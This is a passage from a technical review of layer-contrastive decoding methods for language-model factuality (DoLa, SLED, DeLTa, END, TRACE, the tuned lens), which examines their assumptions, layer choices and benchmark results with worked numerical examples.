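Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the lengths of the two vectors, so a small change between layers can count almost as much as a large one. In the Washington example, a second layer much closer to the end could have logits that differ from the final ones in the same direction as the first layer's, but by a tenth as much. Its JSD from the final prediction would be about 0.001, about 80 times smaller than the first layer's 0.077, so DoLa would not select it. In SLED, its cosine similarity for Olympia would be 0.75, and it would contribute about three-quarters as much to m as the first layer does.

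Any accuracy that SLED gains is therefore evidence about the direction of late changes, not about their size.

Very early layers can cause a different problem by pulling the final prediction towards an even split between the top tokens, whichever of them is true. If a layer gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, each token's squared match is proportional to the square of its final logit's height above the vocabulary average. Suppose that Seattle's final logit is 12.00 above the average and Olympia's is 11.78 above it, which corresponds to probabilities in the ratio of 0.5 to 0.4. With k = 2, this layer's shares are 0.51 for Seattle and 0.49 for Olympia, and many such layers would pull the final prediction towards those shares. *PruneCD* found nearly flat predictions in early layers, so this case is realistic.

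### Does the difference point towards the truth?

Zhang and colleagues' central assumption is that the final layer's prediction is closer to the real distribution than an early layer's, because training compares only the final layer's prediction with real text. For a single true token t, the KL divergence in their derivation reduces to −ln P(t), so the assumption means that t is more probable at the final layer than at the early layer. Training makes this likely on average but can't guarantee it at each position, and the exceptions may well cluster where the model is wrong.

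Zhang and colleagues checked the assumption on 10,000 pairs of vectors from different tokens in FACTOR and different early layers. Each pair consisted of the logit difference and the gradient for the real distribution. Most pairs had a positive cosine similarity, so they concluded that the two directions are close.

However, the cosine can be positive even when the true token becomes less probable. It is positive whenever the true token's logit rises by more than the average logit, where the average weights each token by its early probability. This always happens when the true token becomes more probable, but
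 Seattle's cosine in the table above is also positive, at 0.130, although its probability fell from 0.6 to 0.5. If Seattle were the true answer, the pair would violate the assumption but still count as support for it under this test.

The check also provides little evidence about the positions that matter most, where the final layer is wrong. Much of any passage consists of function words and predictable continuations, which the final layer handles well. If the final layer were wrong at 5% of positions, and the difference pointed away from the truth at all of them, 95% of the cosines could still be positive. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for the errors separately. They also don't compare the true token with its rivals, although SLED generally needs a better match for the true token than for the top-ranked false one to correct an error.

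Whether SLED helps depends on the kind of error. In the Washington example, it helps because the true token, Olympia, gains probability between the early and final layers, even though the final layer's prediction is wrong. If we swap the early and final predictions, Olympia's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Its cosine is then negative, so it gets no share of m, and the update lowers its probability slightly further.

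Errors of this second kind occur. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) shows a TruthfulQA question on which Qwen3-14B favoured the truthful answer at every layer until the last, which switched to "21 years old". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) finds something similar when models count characters. The final layer's feedforward step took about 8% of the probability mass away from the correct answer in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7.5% in LLaMA3.2-3B.

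*Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a Google Research post by SLED's developers, illustrates the method with a word problem about buying six toys at 10 tokens each with a 10% discount. After "6 x 10", the final layer predicts "=", which leads to the wrong answer of 60, but many intermediate layers predict "x", which leads to "x 0.9" and the right answer of 54. The post describes SLED as a weighted average of the distributions from all the layers, and such an average could bring back the "x".

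But the published algorithm averages the matches, not the layers' own predictions, and this can reverse the effect. Suppose the right answer is "x". A middle layer gives "x" 0.6 and "=" 0.3, the final layer gives them 0.3 and 0.6, and the other tokens stay at a combined 0.1. The change from middle to final layer looks like a training step towards "=", so "=" gets 96% of the middle layer's share and "x" gets nothing. SLED could still recover "x" from lower layers where neither symbol had emerged yet. The post may also be loosely describing the per-layer estimates, since the paper lists these in its own arithmetic example.

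### DeLTa: fitting a line through the last layers

Other methods follow each token's score through the layers and assume that a rising score is a sign that the token is correct. In *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*, Das, Jin and colleagues (2024) noted that layer-contrast methods often treat the final layer as the most reliable, and proposed extrapolating the probabilities of critical tokens beyond it. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary linear regression to fit a straight line to a token's logits across the last few layers. It then reads the line at a chosen point, which may be a "virtual" layer beyond the end of the model. It also applies DoLa's plausibility constraint.

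Here is the calculation for a 32-layer model, with invented logits:

| Token | Layer 30 | Layer 31 | Layer 32 | Line at 32 | Line at 32.5 | Line at 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11.17 | 11.42 | 11.67 |
| Olympia | 8 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 10.92 | 11.64 | 12.37 |

Olympia's score is rising faster, so extending the fitted line half a layer past the final layer puts Olympia ahead of Seattle. Reading the line at layer 32 only smooths out the variation between layers, and in this example it increases Seattle's lead.

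In practice, DeLTa mostly smooths the logits across layers instead of extrapolating past the last one. He et al. used validation data to choose the first layer of the fit and the point at which to read the fitted line, for three models on five datasets. In 13 of these 15 settings, the best point was the model's last layer. In the other two, both on TruthfulQA, it was only half a layer further.

In five of the 15 settings, DeLTa fit its line to only the last two layers and read it at the last one. A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so the result is the model's ordinary final logits, with no contribution from the early layers. Only the plausibility constraint can then change the output. He and colleagues also tested that constraint by itself, and its scores are identical to DeLTa's in all five settings. These settings include the largest gains they report on two question-answering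 datasets, 5.0 points on TriviaQA and 2.4 on Natural Questions.

To justify the straight line, He and colleagues measured how well it fits the 50 tokens with the highest final logits. For Llama-3.1-8B, the R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, reached about 0.9 near the final layer. Some of the increase was inevitable, because a line fits fewer points more easily. More importantly, the measurement doesn't distinguish true tokens from false ones. DeLTa relies on Chuang and colleagues' observation that the correct token tends to gain probability in the higher layers, but it gives a false token a bigger boost if that token's line is steeper.

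### Cross-layer entropy: rewarding a sudden rise

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, object that DoLa uses a single contrast layer for every candidate token, although different tokens rise at different depths. Their method, END, gives each token its own score based on how suddenly it emerges. It takes the token's probability at each of a group of layers, divides by the sum so that the values add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the result:

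qⱼ(x) = Pⱼ(x) / Σ Pₗ(x), summing over the layers l in the group

H(x) = −Σ qⱼ(x) ln qⱼ(x), summing over the same layers

The entropy is low if most of the token's probability is concentrated in a few layers, and high if it is spread evenly. END then multiplies the final probability by exp(−λH), where λ sets the strength, so that tokens with low entropy gain ground. (The published formula for H lacks the minus sign. Taken literally, it would reward the steady tokens instead of the sudden ones.)

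Suppose Seattle's probabilities over four upper layers are 0.60, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, while Olympia's are 0.01, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40. Seattle's entropy is 1.38, almost the maximum for four layers, and Olympia's is 0.73. With λ = 1, Seattle's score drops from 0.5 to 0.13 and Olympia's from 0.4 to 0.19, so the method picks Olympia. It would pick Tacoma instead if Tacoma had Olympia's probabilities.

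Wu and colleagues' own example suggests that this danger is real. When LLaMA-2-7B was about to write the name "Sun Yat-sen", the probability of "Sun" rose sharply in the higher layers, but so did the probabilities of "Li", "Ma", "Lin", "Dr" and "Chen". They call all six factual tokens. The rise identifies words that could begin a name, but not which of them is correct. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites earlier research in which correct and incorrect predictions followed similar confidence curves across the layers.

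Entropy also ignores the order of the layers. A token whose probability falls from 0.40 to 0.01 across the layers has the same entropy as one whose probability rises through the same values. END mostly avoids promoting falling tokens because it multiplies by the final probability, which is low for them.

END's answers are more detailed, which is consistent with a preference for names and dates. On open-ended TruthfulQA, Llama-2-7B-chat declined to answer 20.3% of questions with ordinary decoding and 5.5% with END. One question asks what happens to a carp that swims up a waterfall on the Yellow River, alluding to a legend in which it becomes a dragon. The model answered "I have no comment" with ordinary decoding, but with END it said the carp would probably die from the drop in water pressure at the top. Wu and colleagues present this as a reasonable and truthful answer, but the explanation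 looks invented.

SLED can also produce faulty reasoning. Asked whether you can see the moon in Wembley Arena, LLaMA-2-13B with SLED answered that you can't, because London is in the Northern Hemisphere and the moon is in the Southern. Zhang and colleagues include the answer to show, correctly, that SLED avoids DoLa's repetition.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear definition of a factual token, and that END can't help if what the model has learned is wrong or out of date.

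### TRACE: choosing the direction case by case

Ranade's method, TRACE, drops the assumption that changes in the late layers always move toward the truth. It scores a set of candidate answers at every layer by their average log-probability per token, then examines how the scores vary with depth. If they vary in more than one independent way, TRACE finds the layer where one answer leads most clearly. It uses that layer's choice only if the final layer is uncertain and a layer in the upper half separates the top two answers much more clearly. If the scores vary along a single line, TRACE uses a ratio computed from the model's weights to decide how to proceed. For some models, it can switch to a summary of several layers or push the scores away from that summary. For others, including the LLaMA-1 models and Llama-3.3-70B, it uses layer 0 when the final layer has little confidence in any answer.

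The fallback is hard to reconcile with the idea of recovering knowledge from inside the model. Each layer-0 prediction depends only on the preceding token, so the scores can't reflect any of the question except its last token. Ranade leaves layer 0 out of other parts of the method because it "reads the input token rather than evolved candidate evidence". If the fallback still picks more true answers, it is probably because the true and false options are worded differently.

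## How does the choice of early layer change the result?

DoLa selects its contrast layer only from a candidate set that the user chooses. The choice of set can change a benchmark score by several points, and in some models it may determine whether DoLa helps or seriously hurts performance. These effects are also evidence about what the divergence means. If a high JSD showed where a model adds facts, the most divergent layer should usually be a good one to subtract, and adding candidate layers should do little harm.

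### Different tasks favour different layers

Chuang and colleagues compared ranges of layers in the four LLaMA-1 models. On validation data from multiple-choice TruthfulQA, the highest range worked best in every model (layers 16 to 30 of 32 in the 7B model and layers 60 to 78 of 80 in the 65B model). The lowest range always worked best on FACTOR and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. MosaicML's MPT-7B showed the same pattern.

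For StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions take several steps of reasoning, and for a chatbot test that had no validation data, DoLa reused the ranges that had worked best on GSM8K. Its gains on those two tests therefore don't show that the bottom range is best for them.

Their explanation is that TruthfulQA's answers are short and depend on a few factual words, while FACTOR's are long sentences with many words that carry no facts. They think contrasting with upper layers works better for the key facts, and contrasting with lower layers works better for the other words.

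Suppose the next word is a preposition, and the final layer gives "in" a probability of 0.6 and "on" 0.3. If the contrast uses an upper layer that already gives the same probabilities, the ratio of final to earlier probability is 1 for both words, and the model's preference for "in" disappears. A low layer might instead give each word 0.001. The ratios are then 600 and 300, so "in" keeps its two-to-one lead. A long sentence has many such words, so a contrast that removes these preferences could easily do more harm than good, even if it corrects a date.

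The explanation is plausible, but Chuang and colleagues didn't test it, for example by comparing short and long answers within one benchmark.

### Most newer models break the pattern

Sakai and colleagues repeated DoLa's validation procedure on ten models. The four LLaMA-1 models chose the same ranges as before. These are the ranges for the other six, the newest of which date from 2024:

| Model | Layers | Chosen on TruthfulQA | Chosen on FACTOR |
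|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 32 | upper half | lower half |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | lower half | lower half |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | upper half | upper half |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | lower half | lower half |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | lower half | lower half |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | lower half | upper half |

Only Phi-2 follows the original pattern, and Llama-3.1-8B reverses it. The benchmarks are the same ones Chuang and colleagues used, so answer length can't be the whole explanation.

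The reversal in Llama-3.1-8B probably reflects only a small difference in how well the two layer ranges work. Sakai and colleagues also tested a rule that picks layers by attention instead of JSD. For this model, that rule chose the opposite ranges, upper for TruthfulQA and lower for FACTOR, yet both rules scored an MC3 of 30.6 on TruthfulQA and 67.4% accuracy on FACTOR's Wikipedia items. If the two ranges work about equally well, a few validation questions can determine which one is chosen.

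The range matters more in some other settings. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the lower and upper halves of five models' layers on StrategyQA and GSM8K. The better half differed between models on the same task, and DoLa's accuracy was often sensitive to which half was used.

Hugging Face's implementation offers two presets based on the 2023 pattern. In a model with up to 40 layers, "low" means the even-numbered layers in the lower half and "high" means those in the upper half. In deeper models, the presets cover only the first 20 and the last 20 layers, so they skip the middle 40 layers of an 80-layer model. The documentation recommends "low" for reasoning tasks with long answers and "high" for tasks with short ones. Results from Sakai and colleagues suggest that this advice is a reasonable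 first guess for LLaMA-1 but unreliable for later models. Users can also supply their own list of layers.

### Is the most divergent layer the best one?

Chuang and colleagues ran several comparisons of early-layer choices, mostly reported in their appendices. The table shows MC3 scores on TruthfulQA. "One fixed layer" is DoLa-static with the layer that did best on validation data.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
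|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 19.2 | 20.8 | 24.2 | 22.7 |
| Layer 0 only | 30.1 | 30.2 | 31.1 | 31.2 |
| Highest JSD among all even layers | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 31.7 |
| DoLa (highest JSD in the top range) | 32.1 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 34.3 |
| One fixed layer | 40.0 | 38.4 | 33.7 | 35.7 |

Always using layer 0 as the early layer gives between 67% and 84% of DoLa's gain over ordinary decoding. Subtracting layer 0 can't isolate where a fact appears, because all of the model's computation happens after that layer. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore doesn't require finding the right layer.

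On TruthfulQA, the best fixed layer for the 7B model was layer 30, on both halves of the data. DoLa scored 7.9 points lower, although layer 30 was among its candidates. For the 13B model, the best fixed layer was layer 38, and the difference was 3.6 points. Both layers were the last candidates before the end of the model. DoLa picks the layer with the highest JSD, which tends to be at the shallow end of the range. Sakai and colleagues found that it picked layer 16, the shallowest one allowed, in more than 80% of cases when LLaMA-7B answered TruthfulQA, so DoLa on this benchmark is close to using a fixed layer 16.

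In the two larger models, the fixed layer had no clear advantage. The best layer differed between the two halves of the data (50 and 38 in the 33B model, 36 and 72 in the 65B model), and DoLa had the higher MC1 scores.

DoLa probably varies its choice of layer more at names than the 80% figure suggests. In the news-text test on LLaMA-7B, the JSD peaked in layers 20 to 30 at most entity tokens, but at only about a fifth of the others. If DoLa chooses from the upper half of the layers, it must pick one from 20 to 30 whenever the overall peak falls in that range. TruthfulQA's answers consist mainly of ordinary words, which may be why DoLa usually picks layer 16 there. So the rule responds to the type of token, but the comparison with layer 30 suggests that this helps little on TruthfulQA.

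On FACTOR, the fixed layer beat DoLa in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. The winning layers were all very low, between 2 and 10.

The reasoning tasks favour DoLa:

| Task | Method | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Ordinary decoding | 60.1 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| StrategyQA | One fixed layer | 62.8 | 67.4 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| StrategyQA | DoLa | 64.1 | 67.6 | 72.1 | 72.9 |
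| GSM8K | Ordinary decoding | 10.8 | 16.7 | 33.8 | 51.2 |
| GSM8K | One fixed layer | 10.2 | 19.5 | 33.7 | 51.8 |
| GSM8K | DoLa | 10.5 | 18.0 | 35.5 | 54.0 |

Chuang and colleagues write that DoLa consistently outperforms the fixed layer on these two tasks. It does so in all but one of the eight cases, GSM8K with the 13B model. Unlike in the earlier benchmarks, the model here writes its own text, so each choice of layer affects every token that follows.

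Chuang and colleagues also argue that using a fixed layer is unreliable because the best layer depends on the data. On a random tenth of GSM8K's training problems, the best fixed layer for LLaMA-7B was layer 10, which beat DoLa. On another random tenth, the best was layer 2, and layer 10 did worse. DoLa came close to the best fixed layer both times.

Chance could produce the same shift. Each subset has about 750 problems, and LLaMA-7B solves roughly 11% of them, so a score has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. If several layers are about equally good, the best-scoring layer will change from one sample to the next. Whether or not chance is the cause, a small validation set isn't enough to determine which layer is best. DoLa needs only two to four validation runs to choose a range of layers, compared with 16 to 40 to try every layer.

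### What happens when the layer is random?

If the JSD rule does useful work, it should beat picking layers at random. Chuang and colleagues tested this on FACTOR:

| Model | Items | Ordinary decoding | Random layer | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | News | 58.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| 7B | Wikipedia | 58.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| 13B | News | 61.1 | 53.8 | 62.5 |
| 13B | Wikipedia | 62.6 | 54.8 | 66.2 |
| 33B | News | 63.8 | 61.4 | 65.4 |
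| 33B | Wikipedia | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| 65B | News | 63.6 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| 65B | Wikipedia | 72.2 | 67.2 | 72.4 |

Choosing the early layer at random did worse than ordinary decoding in the three larger models. In the 7B model, it improved both scores, by 1.7 points on news and 1.0 on Wikipedia. The paper's claim that random selection does worse, and that the JSD-based strategy is therefore essential, holds only for the larger models.

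DoLa beats random layer selection in every comparison, but this may be more because random selection is inconsistent than because it picks bad layers. Suppose the final layer gives a token a probability of 0.5, layer 14 gives it 0.05 and layer 2 gives it 0.00005. The log ratio is 2.3 with layer 14 and 9.2 with layer 2. If the layer changes at random from token to token, two of FACTOR's nearly identical sentences can get very different scores merely because layer 2 was picked more often for one of them.

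A rule that nearly always picks the lowest layer avoids this noise, whether or not that layer contains any information about facts. Using a fixed layer also avoids it, and did slightly better than DoLa on this benchmark. A fairer control would pick one random layer for each question and use it for all four sentences.

### Choosing the layer by attention

Sakai and colleagues kept DoLa's subtraction and changed only how it picks the contrast layer. Their rules use attention weights. Each layer has several attention "heads", and each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the current token and earlier ones, according to how much information it takes from each. Averaging the heads gives one distribution per layer, over positions in the text instead of over the vocabulary.

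They tested three rules:

- Attention-JSD picks the layer whose attention distribution has the highest JSD from the final layer's.
- Attention-Entropy-Max picks the layer with the most evenly spread attention.
- Attention-Entropy-Min picks the layer with the most concentrated attention.

For example, a layer that divides its attention equally among four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. A layer that puts 0.97 of its attention on one token and 0.01 on each of the others has an entropy of 0.17. Entropy-Min would choose the second layer, on the hypothesis that concentrated attention means the model relies on specific evidence.

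These are the MC3 scores on TruthfulQA:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Attention-JSD | Entropy-Max | Entropy-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 20.6 | 30.5 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 22.4 | 32.9 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 24.6 | 33.0 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 24.8 | 32.7 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.6 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.6 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
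| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.5 |
| Phi-2 | 21.9 | 30.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 34.8 |

In Sakai and colleagues' results, DoLa has the highest MC1 on four of the six main models, and no attention rule has a higher MC3 than DoLa on all six. These results are more mixed than their claim that their rules, particularly Attention-JSD and Entropy-Min, consistently outperform DoLa.

The rule for choosing the early layer makes little difference in several newer models. In Gemma-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, the four rules score within 0.3 points of each other on MC3, and all of them beat ordinary decoding by at least four points. Rules this different shouldn't score so similarly if the gain depended on finding the layer where facts emerge. The early predictions in these models may be nearly flat, in which case subtracting any of them would have about the same effect.

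In LLaMA-7B and Phi-2, however, Entropy-Min beats DoLa by 6.0 and 4.5 points. On TruthfulQA, Entropy-Min's choices in LLaMA-7B range from layer 22 to layer 30, while Attention-JSD, like DoLa, nearly always picks layer 16. Sakai and colleagues suggest that Entropy-Min does better because it adapts to each token. A simpler explanation is that it uses deeper layers, since Chuang and colleagues got an even higher MC3, 40.0, by using layer 30 for every token. The two papers' scores aren't strictly comparable, because DoLa's MC2 is 63.8 in one and 56.5 in the other. Running Entropy-Min and a fixed layer 30 in the same code would settle which explanation is right.

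They also tried using single heads in LLaMA-7B. Head 6 alone raised MC3 to 38.4 with Entropy-Min, and it ranked first on three of five random subsets of 100 questions. However, they had picked it because it disagreed most with the average of all the heads. In Mistral-7B, using the first half of the heads, the second half or all of them made no difference.

Two rules for choosing the early layer can have similar total scores but get different questions right. With LLaMA-33B, DoLa and Entropy-Max used the same range of layers on TruthfulQA, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rule. By the MC1 standard, both were right on 150 questions and both wrong on 469. DoLa alone was right on 111, and Entropy-Max alone on 87. Changing the rule changed the outcome on 198 of 817 questions, nearly a quarter, but the overall scores differed by only three percentage points.

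On FACTOR, the attention rules and DoLa mostly score within one percentage point of each other. The clearest exceptions are the news items with LLaMA-33B and LLaMA-65B, where DoLa scored 63.5% with both models and every attention rule scored between 65.2% and 65.5%. However, DoLa could select layer 0, but the attention rules can't because that layer has no attention step. Their higher scores may therefore come from excluding layer 0 rather than from using attention.

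### Gemma-7B: a gain in one paper, a collapse in another

Two research groups got opposite results when they applied DoLa to Gemma-7B on FACTOR's Wikipedia items. Sakai and colleagues found that it raised accuracy from 60.5% with ordinary decoding to 63.3%, while Zhang and colleagues, who developed SLED, found that it lowered accuracy from 60.42% to 36.07%. Their scores for ordinary decoding are almost exactly the same, so both groups were evidently running the same test on the same model, and the difference comes from how they applied DoLa.

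The studies differ most obviously in which layers are candidates for the early layer. Sakai and colleagues excluded layer 0 and used validation to choose between the two halves of the model. This led them to the upper half, where the candidates were the even-numbered layers from 14 to 26. Zhang and colleagues used DoLa with every layer before the last as a candidate.

If that included layer 0, that layer is the likely cause. Gemma shares weights between its input table and its output head, so layer 0 mostly predicts a repeat of the current input token. The final layer rarely predicts an immediate repetition, so the JSD at layer 0 would be close to its maximum at almost every position, and the rule would repeatedly select that layer. Chuang and colleagues had already excluded layer 0 for MPT-7B, which shares its weights in the same way.

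Sakai and colleagues also found that Entropy-Min still scored 63.2% on FACTOR's Wikipedia items when it used layers 2 to 12 of Gemma-7B. So low layers don't necessarily ruin this model's results when layer 0 is excluded. But Entropy-Min might have avoided a bad layer in that range that choosing the highest JSD would have selected.

With Gemma-2-2B, DoLa lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 40.4% on Wikipedia and from 67.7% to 46.5% on news, even though its candidate layers, again 2 to 12, excluded layer 0. This range was chosen over the upper half of the layers during validation, so the upper half was presumably no better.

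The two groups may also have treated the hidden state differently before applying the output head, or given different scores to tokens that fail the plausibility constraint, and either difference could affect the results. Sakai and colleagues' results suggest that the calculation can be numerically sensitive. For Gemma-2-2B on TruthfulQA, DoLa's MC2 is 3.0, compared with 42.6 for ordinary decoding, even though MC1 and MC3 both rise. The MC2 score looks like either a misprint or a numerical error.

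Neither paper isolates the cause. Someone could isolate it by running DoLa on Gemma-7B with one codebase and three sets of candidate layers: all layers, all layers except layer 0, and the upper half.

### Should more candidates help?

Zhang and colleagues criticize DoLa for doing worse when it has more candidate layers to choose from. They argue that a good selection rule should do at least as well with a larger set, because that set includes every layer in the smaller one.

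The results from Chuang and colleagues support this on a smaller scale. Widening the set from the top range to all even-numbered layers lowered MC3 on TruthfulQA in all four LLaMA-1 models, by between 0.9 and 3.8 points. (MC1 was mixed, and rose in the 13B model.)

A reasonable defense of DoLa is that choosing a range of layers on validation data is part of the method and takes at most four runs. DoLa was not presented as a way to find the best layer in the whole model. Even with all layers as candidates, it beat ordinary decoding by 6.5 to 12 points on MC3 in the LLaMA-1 models. If the collapse on Gemma-7B came from layer 0, the test used a setting that the original paper had warned against.

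Tuning the range of candidate layers on validation data supports DoLa as an engineering method more than it supports JSD as a signal. The divergence was supposed to select the useful layers, but the validation data does part of this by excluding layers that differ greatly from the final one without being useful. Using the size of the JSD to flag doubtful words raises the same problem, because the JSD depends on which layers are in the set, and choosing them may require labelled examples. A range tuned on one benchmark may also be wrong for another.

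### Other ways to choose, and when to contrast at all

Several later methods rely less on the JSD to choose the contrast layer. Das and colleagues select the lower layer by the entropy of the layers' predictions, so the choice no longer depends on the final layer. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes Dynamic Focus Decoding, which adjusts how focused the decoding is based on differences between layers.

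*PruneCD* subtracts the prediction of a weakened model instead of an early layer's prediction. It weakens the model by removing a few of its inner layers, such as 6, 7, 9 and 12. Because the last layers still run, the weakened model's predictions should be worse than the full model's but still meaningful.

Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding (ActLCD), by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, keeps DoLa's range of early layers but adds a small trained policy that, at each token, either applies DoLa's subtraction or leaves the ordinary prediction unchanged. They trained the policy on text in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had marked the false passages using reference answers. The training penalised a missed intervention five times as heavily as an unnecessary one.

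In tests comparing DoLa with ActLCD, applying DoLa at every token often lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, it did so in four of five models, by 0.9 to 4.2 points, while ActLCD raised accuracy in all five. ActLCD's largest gain was in Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 56.0% with ordinary decoding, 56.2% with DoLa and 63.2% with ActLCD. On StrategyQA, ActLCD raised the same model's accuracy from 67.8% to 75.3%.

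If these gains hold up, knowing when to contrast may matter more than refining the choice of layer. But they don't show that the JSD can be used to decide when, because the policy uses the hidden states and logits themselves and learned from labelled errors. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also replaced the policy with a simple threshold on the model's confidence. At all three thresholds they tested, four of the five models did worse on StrategyQA than with ordinary decoding. They didn't report the equivalent test with a threshold on the JSD.

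## How much of the divergence comes from the way early layers are read?

Training fits the output head only to final-layer hidden states. An early-layer prediction can therefore differ from the final one either because the layer doesn't yet contain the right information or because it contains that information in a form the output head can't use. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two predictions doesn't distinguish these causes.

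### Why the output head misreads early layers

An early-layer prediction leaves out the later layers' updates. This matters more if those updates don't average to zero, as they may not. For example, if the later layers lower the comma's logit by 3 at every position, regardless of context, an early-layer prediction makes the comma about 20 times too likely relative to other tokens (e³ ≈ 20). The divergence between layers then includes a large change unrelated to the context.

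Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured this bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. They averaged the early-layer and final predictions separately over many positions, then computed the KL divergence between the two averages. If the early layers were uncertain but unbiased, the averages would match. For most layers, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the divergence between the average final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B was only 0.0068 bits, although the second model is 75 times the size of the first.

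The average KL divergence per token equals this gap plus a second part that depends on the context and can't be negative. So at least 4 to 5 bits of the average KL divergence at those layers comes from a fixed bias toward some tokens over others. This figure doesn't apply to the JSD, which can't exceed 1 bit, but a bias this large will raise the JSD too.

The coordinate system also changes from layer to layer, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. In Pythia-12B, two coordinates with extremely high variance appear at layer 4. Even without those two, the pattern of variation in the hidden states drifts steadily with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer, the only one the output head is fitted to.

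How well the plain readout works depends on the model. It does reasonably well on GPT-2, but in one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct the readout with a small trained "translator" for each layer, and call the result the tuned lens:

Pⱼ = softmax(φ(Aⱼhⱼ + bⱼ))

The vector bⱼ represents the average update from the missing layers, and the matrix Aⱼ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Here φ includes the model's usual rescaling before the output head. In the largest GPT-2, which has 1,600 numbers per hidden state, each matrix would have 2.56 million entries.

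Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the translators, to minimise the KL divergence between the final-layer prediction and the translated early one. It takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The translators learn only from the model's own predictions, so training requires no true-or-false labels.

The training objective is a form of layer divergence, so training lowers divergence by design. Belrose and colleagues measure the improvement with bias and perplexity (how poorly a prediction fits real text), not JSD. Bias fell substantially in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and perplexity was lower than with the plain readout at every layer of the Pythia models. The remaining divergence is better evidence that a layer lacks information, though the layer could still hold that information in a form a linear map can't extract.

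The choice of readout can even reverse the sign of a correlation. For multiple-choice questions, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which Pythia-12B's top answer stopped changing. They compared this depth with how late in training the model settled on its answer. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the plain readout. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

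The way layers are read also affected how well they could be used to detect tampering. In one test, some prompts contained an inserted instruction to print a wrong answer, and a standard outlier detector was run on the log-probabilities of the possible answers at every layer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the AUROC was 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the plain readout. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the plain readout did slightly better, with 0.70 against 0.64 for the tuned lens. The test measured detection of unusual prompts rather than false answers, but it shows that a weak result from the plain readout may be due to the readout itself.

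A trained readout might pick up information that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by erasing directions in the hidden state that mattered to the lens. In Pythia-410M, the directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

The difference between names and function words remains under the tuned lens, which Gupta and colleagues used when they found that function words reach the top rank earlier. But some of that difference may come from how the lens is trained. If a layer held no useful information, its translator could do no better than predict each token at its average frequency. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of text and the final layer is certain of its choice. The JSD would be 0.59 nats when that choice is "the" and 0.69 when it is a rare name, and the gap would come only from how often each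 token appears.

### Flat predictions in Llama-3.1

*PruneCD* examined the plain readout in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 prompts from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. The "pruned" column gives results for the same model with some inner layers removed.

| | Full model | Early layer chosen by DoLa | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy (nats) | 1.37 | 11.75 | 2.27 |
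| Tokens shared with the full model's top 25 | 25 | 0.43 | 15.50 |

An entropy of 1.37 is equivalent to an even choice among about 4 tokens, and 2.27 to one among about 10. The early layer's entropy of 11.75 is equivalent to an even choice among about 127,000 of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. For one question, about who followed Arthur Balfour as British prime minister, the early layer's highest logits were all below 0.3, and none of its top 25 tokens were in the full model's top 25.

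DoLa almost always selected the lowest candidate layer in this model. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, it consistently picked layer 16 when the candidates were layers 16 to 31, and layer 0 when they were layers 0 to 15.

Given these results, DoLa has little to subtract, and subtracting a flat prediction doesn't change the ranking of tokens. Yet DoLa lowered this model's share of truthful open-ended answers from 88.9% to 79.1% and raised the share of informative ones from 42.0% to 66.5%. Something other than the contrast between layers probably contributed, and the repetition penalty is a good candidate. Hugging Face's code applies it to tokens in the prompt as well as in the answer, and this prompt includes an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. With a flat contrast, a penalty of 1.2 makes a repeated token with a probability of 0.5 rank as if its probability were 0.08. That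 would make the model less likely to decline to answer.

### What the code computes

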